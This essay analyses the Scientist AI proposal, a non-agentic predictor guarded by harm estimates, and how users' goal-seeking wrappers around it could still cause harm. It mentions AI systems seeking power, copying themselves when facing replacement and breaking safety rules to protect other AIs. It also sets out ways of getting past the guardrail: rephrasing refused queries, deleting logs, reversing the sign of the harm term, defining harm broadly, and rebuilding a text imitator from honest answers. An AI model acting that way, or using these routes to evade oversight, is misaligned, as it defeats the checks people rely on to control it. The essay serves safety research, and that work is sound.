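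Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves along a line, one step left or right at a time. The published forecast influences the movement, so a forecast of 60% for a step to the right produces a 60% chance of one. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so an invariant predictor that gives 60% for a step to the right at position +3 must give 60% for a step to the left at position −3. It cannot guide the marker to +5 from every starting point, because that would require pushing right at both positions. It could still guide the marker to 0, because a pull toward the centre looks the same after the swap. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the predictor's language can express them, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse either question.

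The authors prove that the ideal honest predictor, the Bayesian posterior obtained by updating the prior on the data, is consequence-invariant. Relabelling the future changes neither the prior nor the data, so it cannot change the posterior. A partly trained predictor will usually violate invariance because its mistakes are uneven, so the authors require invariance only of the training process. They concede that this is hard to certify by observing a predictor's behaviour, and they leave the exact relation between the formal definition and the plain rule about training signals to future work.

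All these requirements apply to training, but the organiser's wrapper runs afterwards and is designed to choose actions for their consequences. The user thus reintroduces the kind of selection that the developer kept out of training.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even with an honest target, training might produce a predictor whose mistakes happen to be dangerous. For example, it could underestimate the harm of its answers in just the cases where doing so lets a harmful plan past the guardrail. The central theorem of the July 2026 paper puts an upper bound on the probability of this.

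The authors fix a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its guarded answers raises the log-odds of that event by more than A_safe, the limit for the whole run. They then sort predictors into bands by loss, a score for how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal. At every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad · R_shell

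R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band, among the predictors that random initialisation can produce before any training. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within a band.

The following numbers are invented. They assume three loss bands and a C_bad of 50.

| Loss band | Dangerous fraction before training | Highest possible fraction after training | Chance that training ends in this band |
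|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1 in a million | 5 in a million | 10% |
| Middle | 0.4 in a million | 20 in a million | 30% |
| Low | 0.2 in a million | 10 in a million | 60% |

R_shell is 0.4 in a million, so the theorem gives a limit of 50 × 0.4, or 20 in a million. Weighting each band by its chance gives a tighter limit of 0.5 + 6 + 6 = 12.5 in a million. The proof is essentially this calculation with symbols in place of numbers. If C_bad were five million, the limit would be 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

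The theorem is therefore useful only if both factors are small. For R_shell, the paper argues that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Its example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 risky turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio's talk has a smaller example from the game of Go. If about one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs a hundred such moves to win, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

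Dangerous predictors come out this rare almost entirely because the errors are treated as independent, which the authors say their theorem does not assume. A predictor that fails to recognise slow psychological harm would make all ten thousand errors for the same reason. If 1% of predictors had that flaw, at least about 1% would be dangerous. The paper's appendix similarly allows that dangerous predictors may be common if the harmful errors are of a kind that can vary widely with little effect on the loss.

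The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by accident. This makes a small value plausible but does not establish one. The main claims have the following standing:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| The ideal honest predictor is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad · R_shell | Proved, assuming that a finite C_bad exists |
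| The training process is consequence-invariant | A requirement for whoever builds it |
| C_bad and R_shell are small | Supported by informal arguments |
| The ideal predictor, behind its guardrail, stays within A_safe | Assumed |
| The prior and the data do not favour harmful outcomes | Assumed |

The paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice. Researchers could search a narrow loss band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

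The paper also has a simpler result for readers who doubt the claim about C_bad. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the ideal predictor, and its guarded deployment becomes as safe as the ideal predictor's. This result doesn't show that a predictor partway through training is safe.

### What the theorem leaves out

Bengio and colleagues list several things that the safety argument does not cover. Four of them matter for wrappers:

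- People may deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm, as they would with a wrapper that has a destructive goal.
- A user may write adversarial queries, for example by rephrasing a refused question until the system answers it. The authors also exclude prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the system will read.
- Someone may build an agentic scaffold on top of the predictor. The organiser's harmless wrapper is already an example.
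- Several predictors may interact, whereas the guarantee is for a single one.

The argument also does not cover scattered honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, repeats that the argument excludes misuse, honest mistakes and agentic systems built on the predictor, and adds that LawZero is now researching agentic extensions.

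A stronger proof of the same kind would still have to exclude misuse. If wrappers could use honest answers that pass the guardrail to raise the risk of the harmful event above A_safe, the ideal honest predictor would itself be dangerous by the paper's definition. The predictors closest to it would most likely be dangerous too, so R_shell could be close to 1 and the theorem would give no useful limit. The safety argument therefore has to assume that the ideal predictor is safe behind its guardrail. The theorem addresses the risk that training gives the predictor something like a hidden goal, and it does not cover risks from the user's wrapper.

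### Honest predictions and dangerous plans

The main objection to locating the agency in the wrapper is that the wrapper may be dangerous there too. Suppose the organiser's program considers two new ways to get a hall. It could tell the manager of a fully booked hall that another group has cancelled, or it could steal an administrator's password for the city's booking system. The predictor gives these honest estimates:

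| Candidate action | Probability of getting a hall | Probability of serious harm to someone |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail three public halls | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Telephone a hotel | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Claim that another group has cancelled | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Steal the administrator's password | 0.90 | 0.85 |

A wrapper that selects actions only by their predicted chance of getting a hall will choose to steal the booking system's password, because access to the system makes success more likely. The predictor has not lied, and neither it nor the organiser wanted power.

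Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that systems which optimise for a goal will tend to seek power and preserve themselves, because doing so is useful for almost any goal. They use this to argue for keeping goals out of the predictor, but it applies to any sufficiently capable optimiser, including a wrapper whose goal is in a text file. In his September 2026 post, Bengio recommends predicting how capable agents will behave by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. The same method is useful for wrappers, and a more accurate predictor will make a wrapper behave more like a rational goal-seeker.

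A program that only compares three polite e-mails will not steal a password. The risk grows as users let their programs compare a wider range of actions, which they will want to do because it also produces better plans.

This weakens the argument that people can read a wrapper's goal. The organiser's written goal is "secure a hall", and her code does not mention theft. The theft appears in the program's records only when the search finds it. She could still catch it there by checking each step before the program carries it out, but she could not catch a motive hidden inside a model this way.

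Imitation queries create a different problem, because the wrapper takes on the habits of whoever it imitates. If the organiser asks what the best negotiator in the city would do, an accurate answer may include a bluff. If she asks what a leading AI assistant would do after learning that its operator plans to replace it, the accurate answer may be that it would try to copy itself elsewhere. *AI Safety* (2026), which discusses Scientist AI as one part of a wider safety system, suggests that imitated human drives may explain some current misbehaviour, such as models breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. The wrapper carries out the behaviour that the predictor forecasts, even though the predictor can make the forecast without sharing the drive.

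Contextualization, which rewrites training text as records of who claimed what, does not prevent this because it keeps the information about how people write and behave. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could in principle recover an ordinary language model's next-word probabilities by asking the predictor about all the continuations of a text that begin with a given word. They present this as evidence that the design loses no predictive power, but it also means that a user with unrestricted access could use honest answers to rebuild a system that imitates human text, including its drives. If each question halves the remaining vocabulary, choosing one word out of 100,000 takes about 17 questions.

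Fornasiere and colleagues would bar public users from asking how agents behave. An effective ban would stop imitation queries and probably this reconstruction, but not the wrapper in the table, which queries the predictor only about the consequences of its actions.

### Asking about the harm

A defender of Scientist AI can point to the harm estimates in the last column of the table. An honest predictor that gives the theft a high probability of success will also give it a high probability of hurting someone, provided that somebody asks about harm. If the organiser gives a hall a value of 1 and serious harm a value of −1, the theft scores 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and the hotel scores 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69, so the wrapper calls the hotel. An agent with a hidden goal might conceal the harm in its own plans, so an honest source of harm estimates is an advantage.

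*AI Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which an agentic scaffold might propose installing a software patch and Scientist AI would forecast the consequences. The arrangement combines these forecasts with independent verification and operational controls across the whole system.

The defence requires someone to specify the harm. When an audience member at Bengio's talk asked how a guardrail would take account of human values, he replied that people should decide what is right and wrong, hopefully through democracy. In the mathematical paper, the designer chooses the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, and that their theorem does not need one that good. But a wrapper optimises against the definition when it searches thousands of actions for one that succeeds without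 triggering the specified harm. If the organiser counts only physical injury as harm, for example, the program will go back to stealing the password.

The query about harm must also include the relevant facts. An e-mail saying that another group has cancelled looks harmless unless the query mentions that the group still expects to use the hall. The predictor's data must also contain enough information about the danger. Bengio and colleagues treat whether it does as a separate question, which their theorems do not settle.

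Even then, a wrapper that tends to select actions whose success the predictor overestimates will also tend to select actions whose harm it underestimates. Suppose the program considers 10,000 actions, and the predictor badly underestimates the harm of one in a thousand. Ten harmful actions will then look safe, and the program will rank any that are also very effective at the top of its list. This can happen without a hidden goal. Bengio accepted in his talk that developers will have to design agents that do not exploit weaknesses in the guardrail. He said he had plans for this but did not describe them.

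Finally, asking about harm helps only if whoever asks is willing to act on the answer. A user who wants to hurt people can leave the question out, or reverse the sign of the harm term in her formula so that the program looks for the most harmful action. Only the developer could then ask on her victims' behalf, and the developer cannot see her goal.

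## The view that harm estimates can limit what a wrapper does

A developer who cannot see the goal in a user's program can still estimate what will happen if the program gets its next answer. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed using a second instance of Scientist AI to estimate whether showing an answer to people would cause harm. The developer's scaffold withholds the answer if the estimated risk is too high. The second instance never changes the answer, so the answer stays honest and only the decision to release it depends on consequences.

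Bengio (2025) explained in an April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, why a predictor should act as the guard. The guard only has to forecast harm, so it needs no goals of its own. Today's monitors are weaker than the best agents and will eventually fail to contain them, while a strong agent used as a monitor might deceive the people relying on it. A strong and honest predictor would avoid both problems.

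A guard for wrappers would have as much information about the world as the model advising the wrapper, but it would receive only what the user's program sends.

### One pass through the check

Suppose the conference organiser's program is considering whether to steal an administrator's password for the city's booking system. It sends the predictor a consequence query about the chance of getting a hall that way. One pass through the check then goes as follows:

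1. The predictor estimates a 0.90 chance of getting a hall, and the developer's scaffold holds this number back for the moment.
2. The scaffold queries the second instance about a specified harm, H. It requests the probability of H if the scaffold releases the number, and the probability of H if the scaffold returns a notice that there is no prediction.
3. The scaffold applies a rule to these estimates and sends the program either the number or the notice.
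4. The program's own code decides what to do next. After a notice, it can simply move on to another candidate action.

The estimate in step 2 is the probability of harm after releasing a number, not the probability that the theft would hurt someone, which was 0.85 in the earlier example. It can be lower because most people who ask such a question may never act on the answer. If the query contains a log showing that the program carried out the last twenty suggestions, the estimate should be much closer to 0.85. A user can delete the log before sending the query, but the July 2026 version of the check also lets the developer include a history of past queries in the context.

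Suppose the second instance estimates the probability of H as 0.0001 if the scaffold withholds the number and 0.0003 if the scaffold releases it.

### A fixed limit and a relative one

In the 2025 version, the generator proposes plausible interpretations of a safety rule, such as "do not help anyone commit a crime". The estimator gives the probability that an answer violates at least one of them, and the guardrail rejects the answer if that probability is above a fixed limit. Bengio and colleagues would use a stricter limit when the estimate is uncertain. With a limit of 0.001, for example, the guardrail releases an answer whose estimated risk is 0.0003.

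The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues replaces the fixed limit with a comparison. For an answer q in a context c, the guardrail calculates

rise = logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, withhold q)

where logit means the log-odds. It withholds the answer if the rise is at least α, the per-answer threshold. Here the odds of harm roughly triple, so the rise is about ln 3, or 1.10. An α of 0.5 lets an answer multiply the odds by no more than about 1.65, so the guardrail withholds the number.

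Both terms are predictions of what happens under an intervention. If people who ask about stolen passwords are more likely to commit crimes anyway, that extra risk appears in both terms and cancels out, so the rise measures only the risk the answer adds.

The two rules can disagree in either direction, as these invented cases show:

| Case | Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Fixed limit of 0.001 | Rise in log-odds | Threshold α = 0.5 |
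|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stolen password | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | Release | 1.10 | Withhold |
| A warning about mixing two drugs | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | Withhold | −0.29 | Release |
| Help with a fraud that is already likely to succeed | 0.50 | 0.60 | Withhold | 0.41 | Release |

The fixed limit blocks the drug warning, even though the warning makes people safer, because the situation was already risky. The relative rule correctly allows the warning, but it also allows the help with the fraud, which adds 500 times as much probability of harm as the password answer does. It would likewise allow help to a wrapper that has nearly completed a harmful job. A developer could apply both tests and exempt answers that reduce the risk, but would still not know how much harm many permitted answers could do together.

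The relative rule also requires very accurate estimates. Bengio and colleagues give no value for α, but say that developers should choose it conservatively to allow for estimation error. If each log-odds estimate can be wrong by up to 0.1, the true rise can exceed the estimated rise by 0.2. A developer who wants to keep the true rise below 0.5 must therefore set α to 0.3. For a rare event, an error of 0.1 in the log-odds is about the difference between probabilities of 0.00010 and 0.00011, and few forecasters could be that precise about something that almost never happens. However, errors common to both estimates largely cancel, so a predictor that doubles both small probabilities still gives almost the same rise. Bengio and colleagues suggest, as future work, estimating the predictor's error so that the threshold can adapt to it.

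For some queries, no single estimate is correct. Calculating a conditional probability requires dividing by the probability of its premise, so if the premise is impossible, any answer is consistent with the training objective. Under the 2025 paper's proposal, the guardrail would reject questions with contradictory or extremely unlikely premises, especially if harm could result. This matters for wrappers because the user writes the log and can put anything in it, including such premises. The same precaution might also block an engineer's question about what would happen if three safety systems failed at once.

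### What counts as harm

The designer must specify H before the guardrail can work, and Bengio and colleagues would allow this to be done in ordinary language. If the wording is ambiguous, an honest predictor should spread its probability over the possible readings, so a dangerous reading raises the harm estimate and makes the guardrail more likely to withhold the answer. Bengio and colleagues can tolerate an imperfect H because the predictor does not pursue it as a goal, and it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis.

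Their examples of H, such as the system escaping human oversight or one actor gaining resources beyond a set amount, are appropriate for studying a misaligned predictor. But releasing the answer about the stolen password would hardly affect the probability of such events. To limit misuse, the developer has to define H to include the crimes users might commit.

Under the relative rule, defining H too broadly can make the guardrail release an answer it would otherwise block. Suppose the developer defines H as "someone in the city is the victim of a serious crime this week", which already has a probability of 0.30. The answer about the password still adds 0.0002, but the log-odds rise by only about 0.001 instead of 1.10, so the guardrail releases it. Defining H as "this user's program causes someone serious harm" keeps the starting probability low, so the check remains sensitive. A developer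 would therefore probably need a separate check for each of many narrow harms, and might leave some out.

### When withholding is not safe

The July 2026 rule treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice. That is reasonable when nothing happens without the answer, as when the organiser's program fails to send an e-mail, but less reasonable for a hospital's wrapper that adjusts a patient's drip, because the pump keeps running at its last setting if no answer comes.

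Suppose the patient has a 20% chance of serious harm if the predictor gives no answer and a 30% chance if its answer is released. Releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.54, which exceeds an α of 0.5, so the guardrail withholds it. Because the rule compares that answer only with giving none, the patient is left with a 20% risk even if some other adjustment would have reduced it to 2%.

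Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They say that the threshold needs a separate analysis where giving no answer carries a risk, and that an agent needs a conservative default action for when the guardrail rejects its proposal. The 2025 paper suggests handing over to a simpler AI with narrower limits, or to a person. A hospital can build such a default into its own wrapper, but the predictor's developer cannot make an outside user do the same. A user with a harmful goal can have the wrapper rephrase the question and try again instead.

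### A bound when nobody knows which theory is true

The rules so far have used a single harm estimate, but theories that fit the same data can imply different levels of danger. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an estimate that would be at least as high as the true risk even when the correct theory is unknown.

The paper compares the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates works badly if that member is in a minority who expect harm. Using the highest estimate is safe, but then one far-fetched theory can block everything. The paper's solution is to consider pessimistic theories only if they are plausible. A theory's plausibility is its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability multiplied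 by how well it predicts the data.

The following table uses invented numbers for three theories about a proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |

The average estimate of harm is the sum of the products, 0.061. If theory 3 is true, the real risk is more than six times this estimate.

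The paper's simpler result is for independent data, in which every observation comes from the same source and does not depend on the others, like repeated throws of one die. The guardrail takes the theory with the largest product, theory 3, and uses its harm estimate of 0.40. With enough data, this estimate is almost certain to be at least as high as the true risk. This is because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability as data accumulate. The selected theory has at least as large a product as the true one but no higher a posterior probability, so its harm estimate must be at least as high as the true theory's. The theorem does not specify how much data this takes.

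A wrapper does not produce independent data, because each search depends on the results of the last one. For dependent data, the guardrail uses a plausibility cut-off, β (written α in the paper, but unrelated to the per-answer threshold). It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose probability is at least β times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories kept. In the table, a β of 0.5 keeps only theory 1 and gives an estimate of 0.01. A β of 0.2 also keeps theory 2 and gives 0.05, while a β of 0.05 keeps all three and gives 0.40.

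Bengio and colleagues prove that if

β < δ · (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least as high as the true risk at every step and for every action. The reason is that evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. If the true theory has a prior probability of 1%, there is at most a 5% chance that its posterior probability ever falls below 5% of that, or 0.0005. A β just under 0.0005 therefore keeps the true theory among the candidates with at least 95% probability.

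The paper also proves a weaker bound that needs no cut-off. For this bound, the guardrail divides the largest product by δ times the prior probability of the true theory. With the same figures, the result is 0.040/0.0005 = 80, which is useless as a limit because a probability cannot exceed 1.

All these bounds require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. In the paper's example of what can otherwise go wrong, a learner predicts tosses of a fair coin but considers only two theories, one with a bias towards heads and the other with an equal bias towards tails. However many tosses there are, the learner keeps swinging between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other. When the theories describe the whole world, nobody can be sure of having included the true one.

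The bounds also do not determine what the guardrail has learned to treat as harm. Under one theory, H might mean that harm occurred, and under another, that somebody recorded harm. The two theories make identical predictions as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of data from that period can distinguish them. With a small enough β, the guardrail will probably keep both. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

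### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each game had ten arms and at most 25 plays. The player could see ten yes-or-no features of each arm, but not the list that determined which features paid. Each of the 1,024 possible lists corresponded to a theory. Every payout included random noise, and the player tended to choose the arms that looked most profitable.

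If a single payout exceeded a set limit, the bandit exploded and the game ended. The limit was roughly the average payout expected from the best arm. An arm with that average payout has a 50% chance of exploding on each play, so the player's interest in winning conflicts with safety.

At each play, a guardrail removed any arm whose estimated chance of exploding was above a harm limit. The researchers compared several ways of making the estimate, over 10,000 games:

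- A guardrail that knew the true theory had almost no explosions with strict harm limits. With a limit of 0.1 it had many, since 25 plays with a 10% risk each would end in an explosion about 93% of the time.
- A guardrail that averaged over the theories had no explosions with strict limits and frequent ones with looser limits. It generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the truth.
- The guardrail with a plausibility cut-off depended heavily on β. With β near 1 it rarely removed an arm, and the bandit often exploded. With β near 0 it removed almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward, even with a loose harm limit.
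- The guardrail that used the largest product was about as restrictive as the one with a low β, although its assumption of independent data was false in this game.

With β in the middle of its range, the cautious guardrail performed much like simple averaging and was only sometimes safer. The guarantee applies only at the restrictive end of the range. With 1,024 equally likely theories, it is informative only if β is below 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

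With larger values of β, the cautious estimate was still at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the overestimates were mostly for the safer arms. When an arm had a 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a high β usually underestimated the danger.

The 2026 relative rule uses the predictor's overall probability of harm, which averages over theories, and allows for error by lowering α. It therefore most resembles the averaging guardrail in the game. The 2025 rule is more pessimistic because it counts a violation of any plausible interpretation. Averaging probably blocks fewer useful answers, but the 2024 bound covers only the cautious estimates, not averages.

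The game was also small enough for a computer to check every theory. For real actions, the guardrail would have to search for a plausible pessimistic theory each time, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem. They suggest training a neural network to propose such theories, or using partial ones, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

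### The price of caution

The first open problem in the 2024 paper is the objection that pessimistic theories block useful answers. A simple theory can fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. The paper suggests having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour so that the guardrail learns which actions it can permit.

Even with better theories, a gate will have to block some harmless steps, because harmful and harmless requests sometimes look the same. *G-CARB* (2026), which studies how harm builds up over an agent's actions, calculates the minimum rate of such blocking. If two runs look identical to the gate up to a critical step that is harmful in only one of them, the gate must let that step through with the same probability q in both. If the harmful version occurs with probability p, the expected harm is p · q. To keep that within a budget b, the gate must block the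 harmless version with probability at least 1 − b/p.

Suppose one in a thousand people who ask for help with a polite e-mail to a hall manager is planning a fraud, and the guardrail cannot distinguish that person from the others. If the developer will accept harm in one case in ten thousand, the guardrail has to block at least 90% of the honest requests, but at one in a thousand it need not block any. More computing power does not change this trade-off unless it helps the guardrail identify the fraudster. Information about the user or her earlier queries may be more useful.

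### Tests on today's systems

Engineers are building gates of this kind for existing agents. *CORA* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a phone through its screen. A small model scores the risk of each proposed action, and the gate executes the action if the score is below a limit. Otherwise a second model decides whether to abort, ask for confirmation or have the agent reconsider. The designers use a separate set of examples to choose a limit that meets a harm budget. They also give harmful actions extra weight when training the scoring model, because such actions are rare.

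This design can offer something better than silence or a plain notice that there is no prediction. Its scoring model also receives the agent's goal as an input, an advantage that the developer of a wrapped predictor lacks.

*ProbGuard* (2026) addresses calibration, meaning whether about 20% of the outputs with an estimated risk of 20% are harmful. Its test uses three language models with eight or nine billion parameters and 1,000 prompts from each of three collections. It also compares calibration across guards of different sizes.

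People can label a text as harmful by reading it, so calibration tests of this kind are practical. The 2026 rule requires an estimate of how much releasing a text changes the chance of a later event, which is harder to check. Nobody can determine that by reading the text, because it depends on what would have happened if the guardrail had withheld it.

Estimates of even simple harms can be hard to calibrate. *Look Before You Restore* (2026), a paper about an agent that repairs damaged images, includes a side test of limits on predicted harm. For each of five groups of examples, totaling 1,097 steps, the researchers looked for a limit that would keep the rate of harmful steps below 25% with 95% confidence. They found limits between 0.46 and 0.66 for four groups and none for the other. They had not recalibrated the predictions, so they warn against reading a predicted value of 0.2 as a 20%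 rate of harm. None of the agents they report on uses these limits.

According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, companies could attach LawZero's planned guardrail to their existing models. Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero, says that Scientist AI will judge the actions, responses and history of other AI systems more accurately and honestly, and block the harmful ones. None of the three papers described on LawZero's research page measures how well a predictor estimates harm. Two explain the Scientist AI design, and the third tests whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity.

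Researchers could test Serban's claim for common harms by comparing predictions with what happens. Testing it for rare harms would take far more data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 released answers leads to harm, a developer would need about 30,000 independent cases in a row without harm. A catastrophe that has never happened has no record, so the guardrail would have to rely on the predictor's causal model.

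## How capable is a wrapped predictor?

People with harmful aims would have little reason to wrap a predictor if the resulting agent lost track of its task after a few steps, because ordinary AI agents would serve them better. But if wrapping produced a competent agent, a very strong predictor would attract them as much as any other strong model, and the guardrail would have to stop far more attempts at misuse.

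People who make the wrapper argument expect a wrapped predictor to be a competent agent, because the predictor supplies most of the intelligence. Branwen's claim that agents learn better than tools is a reason to doubt this. If he is right, a model that has practised acting will outperform one that has only read about it, even if both know the same facts. Researchers have measured this only on language models.

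### From next-word prediction to an agent

Bengio and colleagues claim in their July 2026 paper (Claim 4.9) that a user with unrestricted access could in principle recover an ordinary language model's next-token probabilities from Scientist AI's answers (a token is a word or a piece of one). They call this an engineering requirement and have not tested whether current training methods meet it. If the claim holds, a wrapper that works on a pretrained language model should also work, unchanged, on Scientist AI for such a user. A small program would turn each of the wrapper's requests for text into a series of yes-or-no questions and give the finished text back to the wrapper.

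This would be slow. In the software tests described below, a model may write up to 2,048 tokens at each of 30 steps, or 61,440 tokens. At about 17 queries per token, that is just over a million queries, which would take 12 days at one per second or just under three hours at a hundred per second. A developer would easily notice such traffic. A user with direct access to the part of Scientist AI that generates text could get the text without these queries.

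Claim 4.9 covers only base models, which are language models trained just to predict text. Developers later post-train these models to follow instructions and complete tasks, partly with worked examples and partly with reinforcement learning. Today's best agents have had a great deal of post-training, so their scores do not measure how capable a user's wrapped predictor would be. A base model's performance in a wrapper is more relevant.

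### Base models in wrappers

Agent benchmarks normally assume a model that follows instructions, and a base model in a standard wrapper often produces garbled commands. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem without changing the models, by adapting existing wrappers so that the whole job appears as a log. The model's reasoning appears under a heading, its command between one pair of tags, and the command's output between another. The model continues the log until it has written a complete command. The wrapper then runs the command, adds the output to the log and has the model continue. This is nearly a pure imitation query, because the model only predicts how the record of somebody's work continues.

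The base models got two kinds of help. The log began with three steps from a post-trained agent's run, and these steps were chosen to avoid revealing the solution. The wrapper also gave one hint if the model tried to submit its work before changing any file, and another if it kept repeating a command.

Qin and colleagues tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which a repair counts if it passes the project's tests. In one wrapper the models solved between 7% and 38% of the problems at the first attempt. They solved 13% to 27% of a set of command-line tasks and 15% to 29% of a set of research questions. For two of the models, the researchers compared the base version with the post-trained one on the software problems:

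| Share of runs | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Model tested its work | 86% | 97% | 77% | 100% |
| Model revised the code after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
| Model explicitly submitted a result | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |
| Run ended with no repair at all | 23% | 13% | 35% | 2% |

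The base models achieved about 70% and 50% of their post-trained versions' success rates. Qin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, because the two versions ran under different protocols and post-training combines several methods. Still, the base models repaired more than a third of the problems without any post-training to act. They were weaker at recovering from failure and finishing the job than at finding and testing things.

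Extra attempts make up part of the difference. Given eight attempts, the MiMo base model solved 59% of the problems at least once. The Qwen base model solved 56%, more than its post-trained version solved in one attempt, though that version would also gain from more attempts. But the two base models solved only 82 and 67 of the 500 problems in every one of the eight runs. Someone who can recognise a good result and loses nothing when an attempt fails can therefore get a fair amount of competence from extra queries.

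Longer jobs widen the gap. Suppose a job requires success on five tasks of this difficulty. With MiMo's figures, the base model completes the job with probability 0.377⁵, or about 0.8%, and the post-trained model with probability 0.74⁵, or about 22%. If the wrapper can check each task and allow eight attempts, the base model's probability rises to 0.594⁵, or about 7%.

These results also depend on how the wrapper presents the work. On a sample of 100 problems, the Qwen base model solved 33% with the log format and only 4% when it had to write everything as JSON, a strict data format. Without the three borrowed steps, its score fell from 33% to 24%, and MiMo's fell from 42% to 28%. A determined user would soon get past both problems by copying a working format and a few opening steps from somebody else's log.

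A base model's training data may matter more. Qin and colleagues also followed a model of their own through five stages of pretraining. It solved 10% of the problems at the end of the second stage and 27% at the end of the third, which was the first to include records of agents at work. The third stage also quadrupled the length of text the model trained on, from about 8,000 tokens to about 32,000, so the records may explain only part of the improvement.

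Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI's training data to include records of past tool use, from which the predictor learns what tools return. A developer could try to weaken wrappers by leaving these records out, but a guardrail trained without examples of agents at work would presumably also be worse at judging what agents are about to do.

### What training to act adds

Measuring the value of reinforcement learning requires using the same wrapper before and after training. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, did this with Kimi K2.7 Code, an openly available model that they trained on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of requested features that worked, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked before.

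The model improved on all six benchmarks the researchers tried, by 5 to 20 percentage points. Its score rose from 60% to 65% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, and from 67% to 82% on a set of command-line tasks. On SWE-Marathon, where the tasks are to build complete software systems, some with a limit of up to ten hours, it went from one success in twenty to five in twenty. These figures come mostly from single runs, and the researchers work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks from its own collections.

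Mehta and colleagues also looked at why the model had failed before training. On one benchmark of new features, its median failed run still passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour. The model had typically dropped a requirement, tested only the cases it had already thought of, or broken something else. They conclude that it already had most of the knowledge and that training taught it to finish the work. The base models in the table show much the same weakness. However, Kimi K2.7 Code had already been through post-training, so the experiment measures the effect of more reinforcement learning, not the effect of the first round. The same limitation applies to many published gains. *SWE-Universe*, for example, reports that reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model from about 32% to 42% on repairs in several programming languages, but such a gain is weak evidence about a pure predictor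 unless the starting model was one.

A wrapper can supply some of this finishing skill. It can refuse a submission until the tests have run, or restart a run that has begun to repeat itself. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which a fixed model's score on command-line tasks rose from 53% to 67% after engineers changed its instructions, added supporting code and made the wrapper check the model's work. ("Harness" is another word for a wrapper.) Such checks work well in programming, where tests exist, but a program has no comparable way to check whether a hall manager has taken offence at an e-mail.

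Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that it mainly raises the probability of successful behaviour the base model could already produce. This view is supported by evidence that base models often catch up with trained ones when both get many attempts. If the view is right, a user can replace training with repeated attempts. Suppose a base model succeeds at a task 5% of the time and a trained model 50% of the time. With fourteen attempts, the base model has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴), roughly the same as the trained model has with one. The user still has to be able to run all fourteen attempts and recognise a successful one.

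Most of that evidence comes from problems such as mathematics, where the model does not interact with anything. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied the question using a small model with a search tool. They ran the model in the same loop before and after reinforcement learning on 200 questions, and gave each version 64 attempts at every test question. One set of 100 test questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The starting model answered 77 of these correctly at least once, and the model trained with reinforcement learning answered 81. A third version, trained on worked examples of the same 200 questions, answered 73.

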